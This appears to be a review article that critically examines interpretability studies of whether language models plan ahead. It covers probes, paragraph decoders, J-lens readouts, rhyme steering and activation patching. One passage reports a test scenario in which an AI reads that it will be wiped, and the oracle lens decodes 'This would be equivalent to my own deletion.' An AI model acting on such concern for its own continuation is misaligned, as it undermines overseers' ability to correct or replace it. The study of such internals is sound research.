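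Each probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. Its input was the activation from a single layer of the model. The team trained each probe on 60% of the examples, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They report the test score of the best combination of layer and probe size, averaged over three runs.

The paper reports its scores in plots, not tables. For the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts cluster around the true values. The correlation is weaker for the base models but still positive. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model. The classes were balanced, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the two remaining properties. Probes trained on one dataset also beat chance on a second dataset for the same task, though they did less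 well than on the first.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models learn to plan the content of an answer in pretraining, but also need post-training to plan its length and number of steps. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the chat models received a plain instruction while the base models mostly received a few worked examples to imitate.

To study the effect of size, the team compared how well probes predicted response length and story animals in chat models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, but across families they did not reliably do so. Even within a family, the improvement does not necessarily mean more planning. Larger models usually have wider activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with, and their answers may be more regular.

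### What the prompt gives away

A probe could do well on all six tasks without finding a plan, because the prompts help to predict the answers. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" is likely to get a long reply. A maths problem with five quantities usually takes more steps than one with two, and a model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure medical question than an easy one. In one multiple-choice question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were and "populated areas" is an option, so any reader can guess what the model will choose.

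The control for this is a matched baseline given only the prompt. The models always chose the most likely token, so the prompt determined the whole response. The baseline's power therefore has to be limited, because a baseline that could run the model would predict the response perfectly.

Dong and colleagues did not use such a control. They compared the probes with random guessing and with the models' own forecasts, which they obtained by asking each model, in separate runs, to estimate the length of its answer or name the animal in advance. The base models' forecasts were about as accurate as chance or worse, the chat models' were only slightly better, and the probes were far more accurate than both. The team infers that activations contain more information about a planned response than the model can state. But a model may be bad at estimating its own token count even if a regression fitted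 to many examples of prompts and lengths can predict it well. The probes would then outperform the models' forecasts even if they used only the topic and difficulty of the question.

Another problem is that the scores combine the probes' predictions from before the first token of the response with predictions from much later, when the response already contains text such as "As Dependable was cruising down the highway". According to the paper's appendix, the team enlarged both the training and test data by cutting responses off several tokens before the animal, the chosen option or the end of the text, and adding the activations from that point.

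A further experiment tested positions separately, applying the probes for story animals and for correct answers at evenly spaced points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The high accuracy at the start is good evidence that the main result does not come only from the late examples. Dong and colleagues interpret the curve as three phases, in which the model first forms an overall plan, then attends to local wording and finally settles the details. The dip could also come from the training data. If the probes were trained mostly on activations from the start of a response and from shortly before the key word, they would be least accurate in between, whatever the model was doing there.

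### How much of the work the probe does

Suppose an activation encodes how many quantities a maths problem contains but nothing about its solution. A flexible probe can still learn from examples that more quantities mean more steps, and so predict the number of steps quite well, even though the model may never have estimated that number.

One remedy is to keep the probe simple. Another is to train the same probe on a task the model has no reason to solve, such as predicting a random number that the experimenter assigns to each type of problem. If the probe learns the random numbers as easily as the step counts, its success with the step counts is weak evidence about the model.

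Dong and colleagues varied the size of the probe but included no arbitrary task. Accuracy stopped improving at about 8 hidden units for correctness and factual verdicts, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and multiple-choice options. They take these small numbers as a sign that the information is easy to extract. That is reasonable, but even eight units connected to an activation of about four thousand numbers have over 30,000 adjustable weights. The tests on second datasets are more informative because they show that the probes did not just memorise the quirks of one dataset. The probes could still rely on general rules of thumb, since problems with more quantities tend to need more steps in any dataset.

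Correctness and factual verdicts were about equally decodable in all but the first few layers, whereas length and steps were clearest in the middle of the network and the animal or option in later layers. The team thinks the model encodes the first two properties early, but it seems at least as likely that early layers encode a question's topic and that some topics are harder than others. The late appearance of the animal and the option fits planning better, because choosing among specific words should take some computation.

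### Decoding a paragraph from a line break

*ParaScopes* (2025) attempts to decode text, rather than a single number such as length or one of four labels for a story's animal. A ParaScope is a decoder designed to reconstruct the next paragraph from the activations at the blank line before it. The first large experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, which wrote 100,000 responses containing about a million paragraphs.

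The researchers built two decoders. One, called "continuation", needs no training. They ran the model on a context containing only a start-of-text marker and a blank line, replaced the activations at the blank line with those saved from the original response, and let the model continue writing. The context did not include the prompt or any earlier paragraph, so any similarity between the new text and the original had to come from the saved activations or from the model's general tendencies.

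The other decoder relies on SONAR, a machine translation system that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and can expand them into nearly the same passage. The researchers fitted a map from the activations at the blank line to the SONAR numbers of the paragraph that followed, then used SONAR to expand the predicted numbers into text. A linear map did almost as well as a network with two large hidden layers, which is some reassurance that the decoder was not solving the task by itself.

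Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the reconstructions against the original paragraphs. With SONAR, 83.2% were in at least a similar field to the original, compared with 52.5% for the continuation decoder and 5.0% when the model wrote from the blank line alone, without saved activations. Giving the model the first five tokens of the original paragraph instead of the activations raised the figure to 62.2%, and giving it the first ten raised it to 84.0%.

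The grader judged only 1.9% of the SONAR reconstructions mostly coherent, compared with 53.0% of the continuation decoder's outputs. This gap is expected because the continuation decoder uses a language model, which can write fluent prose from very little information. Both methods lost most details, and only 15.4% of continuations and 3.6% of SONAR texts reached a moderate match, which the *ParaScopes* rubric describes as shared details with some supporting facts.

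The activations at a blank line hold the subject of the next paragraph but, as far as these decoders can detect, little of its outline. The subject is also the easiest thing to guess from the text so far. When the researchers gave the model all of the preceding text and had it write the paragraph again, 99.0% of the results were in a similar field. This shows how predictable the subject was, but it compares a whole language model with a simple map. A fairer test would fit the same kind of map to the SONAR numbers of the preceding paragraph, which the first experiments did not do.

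In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested where the information first appears. They told Gemma-2-9B to write a paragraph about one subject and then a paragraph about another, without naming either, and applied the continuation decoder at positions before and after the paragraph break in 20 such texts. The decoded text almost never resembled the second subject before the break, but did from the break onwards. The prompt had specified both subjects, so the model had access to the second one throughout. Since this decoder detected it only once the model was about to write about it, the result is weak evidence for planning far ahead.

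### Lists of eighty words

A word can appear in a readout merely because it is associated with words already in the text. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the J-lens at every comma. They counted a list word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens in at least one workspace layer.

After only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words came from one category, nearly the entire list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, however long the list was, and only one or two were present in a single layer. The readout covers the top 25 words in each layer, so 80 related words can fit only because different layers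 show different ones.

The team concludes that the model represented the category rather than dozens of separate items, and that the lens showed this as many members of the category. When a list changed from animals to colours after eight items, a single colour word was enough to make colours dominate the readout. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category filled the readout during its own block and disappeared within a few words of the start of the next block.

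If "octopus" is the sixtieth word in a list of animals, it is probably already in the readout at the fifth comma, 55 words earlier. A study that scored readouts by whether their words appeared later in the text would count this as a correct forecast from more than a hundred tokens away. But the experimenters wrote the list and the model only read it, so there was no plan to write "octopus". Ordinary prediction may also contribute to the readout, because the word after each comma is likely to be another animal.

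The lists of unrelated words control for association here. The team also checked words that never appeared in the prompt, to see how often a word appears in the readout by chance. For text that a model writes itself, the control should be words that are just as closely associated with the prompt but that the model does not go on to write. In the couplet about the carrot, one could keep the carrot and change the rhyme, for instance to "He saw a carrot and had to eat it". If "rabbit" ranks as high at the end of this line as it does after "grab it", its rank reflects the carrot rather than the coming rhyme. Even if "rabbit" ranks higher after "grab it", that would not show planning, since the sound of "grab it" may be enough to raise its rank.

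In Dong's story task, the probe has to choose among four animals, so a general rise in animal words would not help it. Specific associations would still help, since a story set in a park suggests squirrels and birds regardless of any plan in the model.

The studies controlled for different things:

| Study | Could the text alone predict it? | Does the decoder solve the task? | Is it only association? |
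|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Not tested; compared with guessing and the models' own estimates | Probes of different sizes; second datasets | Choice among four animals |
| *ParaScopes*, first experiments | Paragraph rewritten from the full text or from its first tokens | Linear map against a larger network; one decoder without training | Not tested |
| Word lists of Gurnee and colleagues | Does not arise, since the model wrote nothing | No decoder trained on the lists | Unrelated words; words never shown |

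None of them combines a matched text-only predictor with a test for association, and a claim that a model has planned one particular word would need both.

### Phrases from the oracle lens

A list of single words often doesn't show whether the model is preparing to write those words or only representing the topic of the text. The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues tried on Claude Haiku 4.5, returns phrases, which make the difference easier to see.

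It requires two additional models, a reconstructor and an oracle. The team trained the reconstructor to convert any phrase into the kind of vector that the template lens would assign to it. They then froze the reconstructor and used reinforcement learning to train the oracle to propose phrases for a given activation. The oracle's reward depends on how closely a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' vectors matches the activation. On new transcripts of the Assistant's turns, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the activations, after a rescaling that makes all directions vary equally.

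If the oracle and the reconstructor were trained together, the oracle could use made-up statements as a private code that the reconstructor learns to decode. Freezing the reconstructor reduces this risk, though the oracle can still earn reward for a phrase that is only roughly on topic.

At most positions, the phrases looked like text that was likely to come next. After "for k" in code, for example, the oracle produced the rest of a loop over a dictionary. At full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, the phrases were often comments on the situation instead. In one test scenario, an AI system reads in an email that someone will wipe it that day. At the email's timestamp, the oracle returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". At the indentation before the last line of a buggy function, it returned the start of the error message that the bug would cause.

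The team also let Haiku continue writing from these two positions. It produced ordinary local continuations, such as "2 hours ago" after the timestamp and "return d" in the function, and nothing like the comments. The oracle's training didn't distinguish punctuation from other positions, so Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the activations themselves differ. Activations in the middle of a sentence may mostly represent upcoming text, while those at its boundaries may mostly represent an assessment of the text. So far the evidence for this is a set of examples, without a count of how often each kind of phrase occurs.

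These comments cannot be forecasts of the next few words, but they might be forecasts of the Assistant's later reply. When the model is reading an email, the next few words are still part of the email, and the reply starts only after it ends. In that reply, the model may well reason about its own deletion or point out the error in the code. To tell whether a phrase is a silent comment or an early piece of the reply, researchers would have to compare such phrases with many replies the model goes on to write, as well as with the text that immediately follows.

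## Experiments that change a planned word

A probe can find "rabbit" in a model's activations at the end of a line of verse even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation while the model is running and compare the resulting line with the one it writes without the change, looking at both the last word and the words before it.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

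Lindsey and colleagues first looked for the activations that had led Haiku to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". They used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers with many "features", which are similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They traced "rabbit" back through the features that had contributed to it, to the line break after "grab it". Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the second line began.

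The trace describes the imitation of Haiku, so the team checked it on Haiku itself. Suppressing "rabbit" and adding "green" changed the ending of the line, as described earlier. The team tried such a change at different tokens, one at a time, and it affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. They also traced the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons, and those promoted "like".

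The team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. In some of the published examples, the rest of the line clearly prepares for that word. After a first line about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". But the 70% figure covers only last words, and the team doesn't report how often the earlier words changed to fit. One line listed among the successes for "rabbit" ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

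The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether the transcoder missed them in the other poems or Haiku does not always plan. For the carrot couplet, there is good evidence that the representation at the line break causes the last word and shapes the words leading up to it. How general this is in Haiku is less clear, and only Anthropic can run the experiment again.

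### A swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* changed features from a transcoder, whereas *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* changed J-lens vectors by swapping the strengths of two words. In one example from the second paper, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the second line with "coming fight". When "fight" and "light" were swapped, it ended the line with "morning light".

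Both endings rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the word but kept the rhyme. In this respect it is a better test than injecting "green" into Haiku, which made the model abandon the rhyme. The result supports the third of the five claims, that the representation causes the later word. It also supports the fourth, because "coming" changed to "morning", which leads naturally to "light". However, "morning light" is a stock phrase, and preparing a two-word phrase takes less planning than arranging a whole line.

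The swap would also support the fifth claim, that the model chooses among several candidates, if "light" was already a candidate before the swap. A successful swap does not show that it was, because the formula works for any pair of words, even when the model represents only one of them.

This is a single worked example, and we can't use the high success rate of swaps in one-word answers to estimate how often a swap would change a planned rhyme.

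### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a much simpler method and applied it to 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted first lines into ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". To move a model from family 1 to family 2, they took the difference between the average activations at the end of the lines in each:

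$$s_{1\to 2}=m\,(\bar h_2-\bar h_1),\qquad m=1.5.$$

They computed the averages from 85 lines per family, then added the vector at one layer and one token while the model completed each of 20 new lines 50 times. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and token where steering worked best.

After steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the right one. Steering did substantially worse only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are also the worst at rhyming without steering.

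To test the words in between, the team showed the model each second line without the first line of the couplet, removed the last word and had the model complete it. The model then had no reason to rhyme, so any preference for the right rhyme family had to come from the remaining words of the second line. In all the models, normally written lines were completed with a word from their own rhyme family more often than lines written for other rhymes were completed with a word from that family. Steered lines were completed with a word from the new family about as often as unsteered lines were with a word from their own.

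After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". A reader who sees only "bathed in a golden" will probably guess "light".

The subject of the first line, rather than planning, could explain the result for normal lines. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the dark, and a second line about the dark may lead to "light" even if the model has not planned the rhyme. Steering largely rules this out because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. However, the average over "-ight" lines could still carry their typical subjects. The team checked the training lines by hand and replaced the sets in which one word dominated.

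Steering towards a single word worked less well than steering towards a sound. When the team tried to make the second line end in "night" or "light", which rhyme, they could change the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words appears only in larger models. At the end of the first line, most of these models may therefore represent a sound that the next line has to match, rather than a word like "rabbit".

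### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion using transcoders for five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and the smallest mostly failed to.

The larger models showed little sign of a plan when they started the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This retrieved the rhyming sound late, when it was needed, and the sound then promoted a matching word.

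To test for planning, the team multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The new words before the rhyme did not make it more likely: when the team cut off the last word and had the steered model finish the line, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often from the line written under steering and from the original one. Without steering, the models completed even the lines written under steering with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

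Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and did find that the earlier words favoured the rhyme. They removed the first line, so even a slight tendency in the remaining words could show. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and in their main comparison they also kept steering, so the model had other ways to find the rhyme and a slight tendency could easily disappear. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. Both results make sense if the earlier words in Qwen's second lines slightly favour the rhyme but the rhyme doesn't depend on them.

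The models also showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of Qwen's couplets, a feature for one specific word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote "in the night". The team used such features to steer the models on 100 children's stories, then checked whether each continuation contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it. The share that met all three conditions grew with model size but stayed small, and it depended heavily on steering strength.

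### Articles, verbs and model size

Much of the evidence that planning grows with scale comes from a simpler task, in which the planned word determines the form of the word just before it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". Every model did well when the right article was "a". The models with up to 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" every time. The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the models with at least 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

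Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Turning them off made the models less likely to write "an", and multiplying their activations by five fixed many of the errors, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect in the "a" cases, presumably because the models write "a" by default, without relying on features for the noun.

Strengthening the direction for "accountant" might also strengthen the direction for "an" just because the two are similar, with no planning involved. To test this, the team strengthened the "accountant" features again while holding all the other features fixed. This harmed the models' choice of article as often as it helped, so most of the normal effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". In another experiment, which fits the planning account less well, steering with the planning features often made a model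 write the planned noun but seldom the article.

The results in other tasks were mixed:

- In 360 sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is" when one animal remained. They still gave the right number afterwards, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog".
- In 411 Spanish descriptions, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and interventions had little effect, mainly because few planning features were active.

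The team takes the first result as proof that small models can do the sum and fail only at planning. But a small model may not work out the number until it has to write it, in which case it couldn't have used the number to choose the verb.

Maar and colleagues found planning in models of all sizes, from 1 billion parameters up. The shift between "a" and "an" described earlier appeared in all 23 models. This doesn't contradict the poor scores of small Qwen models, because Maar's team chose questions that small models could answer and put two examples in every prompt, one with "a" and one with "an". They also measured whether an intervention could change the article, rather than whether the model chose the right one unaided. The thresholds of 1 billion and 14 billion parameters therefore come from different tests.

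Steering changes the article more easily than the answer. On questions that strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun far less often than a question about that noun would have. In one test, Gemma 3 27B was asked how many keys were left, and the answer began "Now there". Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the number in only 9% of cases. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in about half of the cases, but never changed the number to 3. This second vector seems to have carried the plural but not the planned number.

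A control experiment tested whether steering had changed only the verb, with "is" then leading the model to write "1". The team added "is" to the prompt without steering the activations, and the model never wrote "1". Steering had produced "1" in 58% of cases on one prompt, so the vector must have affected the number there by some route other than the verb.

### A model that improvises

Nainani and colleagues found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet. To see what the model did instead, they collected the roughly 26,000 latents that explained most of its prediction of the last word, "habit". One group of latents responded to sounds such as "et", and another to words of compulsion such as "must". Latents for "habit" mattered only at the last position, so the team concluded that the model had improvised.

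That verdict depends on looking for a specific word rather than a sound. Their first criterion requires a latent to promote the exact future token, which a latent for a sound would usually not do. Gemma-2-2B could therefore have kept the sound of "grab it" in its activations from the start and still have counted as improvising. Most of the evidence from Maar's team, in contrast, is about sounds.

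Nainani's team also applied the criteria to programming. They chose 60 short Python problems that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B solves and classified its behavior on 24 of them. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. It could switch between the two within one program, and the team found no rule for when it planned and when it improvised.

In one of the better cases, the task was to find the largest number that can be made from a list of digits. The model began its code with "digits" so that it could write "digits.sort()", and a latent for "sort" was already active just before it wrote "digits". With that latent suppressed, the program began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed its tests.

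A second case is much less convincing. The problem was to compute the $n$-th tetrahedral number, and the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The pipeline traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to a first-layer latent at the word "find". At that point the prompt reads only "Write a function to find". The attention mask hides everything after that word, so the activation there cannot depend on what the function should compute, and the latent cannot hold a plan for the formula. Suppressing the latent still changed the program, so an intervention can meet both criteria at a position where a plan is impossible.

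### The last word or the line break

In Haiku, the plan seemed to be represented at the line break. Maar's team could steer all 23 models by intervening at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of the two positions, covering 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyme word a model would write. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than one token later. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. On ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the signal was specific to verse.

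They then used activation patching, which replaces activations instead of reading them. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear", and copied the activation at one position from the second run into the first. They counted the patch as successful if the completion rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of lines and 20 samples for each. The table gives the share of completions with the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

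| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, a probe could decode the rhyme from the activation at the line break, but changing that activation had almost no effect. This is the clearest case in these studies of an activation containing information that the model doesn't use.

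In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, patching the last word worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. These five alone reproduced about 90% of the effect.

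An effect at the last word is also weaker evidence of planning than one at the line break. In the first layers, the activation at "fright" represents little more than the word itself. Replacing it with the activation for "fear" is then almost the same as editing the poem, so the next line should rhyme with "fear". In Qwen and Llama, the last word kept its influence through all the layers, which fits the late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen found. A line break has no sound of its own, so if the rhyme can be changed there, the model must already have stored information there that affects the rhyme.

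Model size does not explain why the line break matters in some models but not others. It matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3-70B. Size may still matter within a family, since Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the four Gemma-3 models, was the only one of them to use the line break.

The tokenizers also differ. Ma and Rui's first lines end in a comma, which Qwen and Llama merge with the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps the two separate. But the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokenizer as the largest and still don't use the line break. Maar and colleagues got the same results as Ma and Rui for Qwen and Llama, and the lines they print have no comma at the end.

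The method does not explain the differences among open models either. Ma and Rui repeated their comparison in the largest model of each family with steering vectors much like those Maar's team used, and the pattern did not change. The most likely reason some Gemma models use the line break is therefore something in their architecture or training, but nobody has identified what it is. The method may matter for Haiku, though. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team did not analyse the activations on the last word of the first line. The directions that Lindsey's team moved from token to token also stood for words like "green", not for rhyming sounds. Haiku may therefore use both the last word and the line break, as Gemma 2 9B does. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads read from both positions, and they accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets.

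### Does steering create the plan it finds?

Haiku would not normally end a couplet with "green" when the first line ends in "light". An injection at the line break makes it do so, which shows that the network can write towards a word placed there, but not that it places words there without intervention. Steering might push the activations into states that never arise in ordinary use, and the model's response to those states might reveal little about how it usually writes.

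A crude version of the objection says that any disturbance of the same size would have done the same. The controls mostly answer this:

- Hanna and Ameisen repeated their article and verb experiments with randomly chosen active features. Turning these off occasionally did harm, but strengthening them never improved the choice of word.
- Ma and Rui patched in a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both gave the new rhyme close to 0% of the time, while the real patch reached 90% in Qwen3-32B and 96% in Gemma-3-27B on one pair of lines. They ran these two controls only at the last word. At the line break, they patched random sets of attention heads instead, and these also had no effect.
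- Nainani and colleagues withheld judgement when steering produced nonsense, as when a strong push turned a program into a stream of the word "the".

The tetrahedral number shows how weak the evidence becomes when success means only that a word disappears.

These controls do not address a subtler version of the objection, which is that an inserted plan might work as intended even though the model's own activation at that position normally has no influence. Patching reduces this concern because the model itself produced every inserted activation on a similar line, but it does not eliminate it. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the activation at the line break in Gemma-3-27B may have an effect only when someone patches it.

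Experiments that only remove features are better evidence that a model uses its own representation of a planned word than experiments that insert them. When Hanna and Ameisen turned off the features for "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an", so in that case it had been using its own representation. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku is weaker evidence of the same kind, because the team pushed against the features instead of just setting them to zero.

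The best evidence of this kind for the line break comes from Maar and colleagues, who blocked attention to parts of the first line in Gemma 3 27B without adding any vector. When they blocked both the last word and the line break, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only the last word, it still rhymed and its second lines still led up to the rhyme, presumably because the information stored at the line break was enough. It also did well when they blocked only the line break, but its second lines led up to the rhyme most reliably when it could attend to both. In normal use, then, the line break seems to be one of two sources for the rhyme.

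## Words that are represented but never said

Many words in J-lens readouts never appear in the model's output, unlike a planned rhyme such as "rabbit", which the model eventually writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it writes "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the readouts of the middle layers. The model may first identify the animal and then use it to find the number of legs, or "webs" may activate "spider" by association while the model gets the "8" some other way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens paper for general readers, compares a word that is activated but not used to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

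### Hidden steps in a question

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with the same swap they used on sports and rhymes. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The hidden word can be in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet answers with the Chinese character for "big", but the English words "big" and "bigger" also appear in the readout. Swapping these English words for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese character for "long".

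For a larger test, the team wrote 50 factual prompts with one hidden step each and chose the replacements at random from the same category as the original word. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fit the replacement became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the other trials, the model may have reached the answer in a different way, or the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for the concept.

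The successful swaps might have worked without a second step. J-lens vectors come from average effects on the output, so the vector for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", and swapping it in would insert the answer directly. To check this, the team compared swaps of the hidden words with swaps of the answers over different ranges of layers. If the hidden-word swaps worked only by inserting the answer, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. The hidden-word swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

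This shows that the model represents the animal before the number, but may not fully rule out the other explanation. A swap can only exchange what is present, and the earlier layers may contain very little "8". Swapping the animals, by contrast, inserts "ant" at full strength, along with any "6" that its vector contains.

An experiment on arithmetic gives stronger evidence. Computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 gives 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, these three numbers reached the top of the readout in that order, at successively later layers. In swap experiments on Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Both swaps inserted the same number, so the vector for 63 cannot have carried the answer, and later layers must have performed the remaining operations on it. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect,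 which suggests that the first addition does not use the J-space.

The team also tested whether the model uses a single hidden word to answer several kinds of question. They replaced the hidden word "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to those for China. Anthropic presents this as evidence that many processes use one shared representation, but the results were mixed across the full set of sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the team doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. It worked better when the original word was more strongly represented beforehand, and number words were represented most weakly.

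### How much of the concept the J-lens captures

The success of these swaps does not show that J-lens vectors are special, because an activation might represent "spider" in several ways, and changing any of them might change the answer. In the sport-naming task, the small J-space part of a concept had nearly all the effect on what the model said. The team repeated that comparison for concepts the model uses but does not say.

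They first built a direction for each hidden concept without the lens. For China, for instance, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, which explained about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they ran swaps along each part on 90 prompts:

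| What the team swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the team held the concept's J-lens strengths at their normal values, as in the sport task. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder acts mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But some of the drop may occur because holding these strengths fixed also keeps the original concept in place, where it still favours the original answer. The remainder's 28% is also much higher than its 5% in the sport task, so what lies outside the J-space seems to matter more for working out an answer than for naming a choice already made.

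### Present but unused

The same readout word can control the answer to one question and do nothing for another. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. On a Spanish passage, they gave the model four kinds of task:

- name the language;
- answer a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it;
- continue the passage;
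- say whether the passage switches to another language partway through.

"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four. The team then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model named the language as French, and the author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Asked for the word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

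The team concludes that reports and flexible inferences use the J-space, while practised skills such as continuing a text bypass it. Their method weakens this conclusion a little, because they made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage kept its original activations, which the model could use directly to continue in Spanish. The result shows that continuing the text does not depend on the representation of "Spanish" at the question, but it may still depend on the same representation within the passage. The tasks still differ, because the model could also have used the passage to name the language, yet the swap changed that answer every time or nearly every time.

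The line-length passages had breaks at a roughly constant width, so a model needs to track how many characters fit on a line to continue them properly. Sonnet broke its lines at about the right place, but its readouts contained no numbers. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more positions, though the model wrote just "F".

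They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, this time at all positions. The answer "46" became "65" and the "F" became "S", but the model still broke its lines in the same place. The unchanged line break proves little by itself, since a swap changes almost nothing when the numbers are absent. The stronger evidence is that the model used the line length even though the readout contained no trace of it. The pattern was the same across eleven passages.

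A word's absence from the readout therefore does not mean that the model lacks the information. Which words appear depends partly on the question the model is answering. In another test, the team put one of two questions before the same passage. When they asked for the next word, the model chose one in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place.

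A readout word can also differ from what the rest of the activation represents. When the team told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose in the readout. The instruction hardly changed the value of a probe for real Python code, from which the team had removed the J-space part. Actual Python code changed that value by several standard deviations. The readout word came from the instruction, while the model still represented the code as JavaScript.

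### Removing the words altogether

All of these experiments changed one or two chosen words. To find out which tasks depend on the J-space as a whole, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer.

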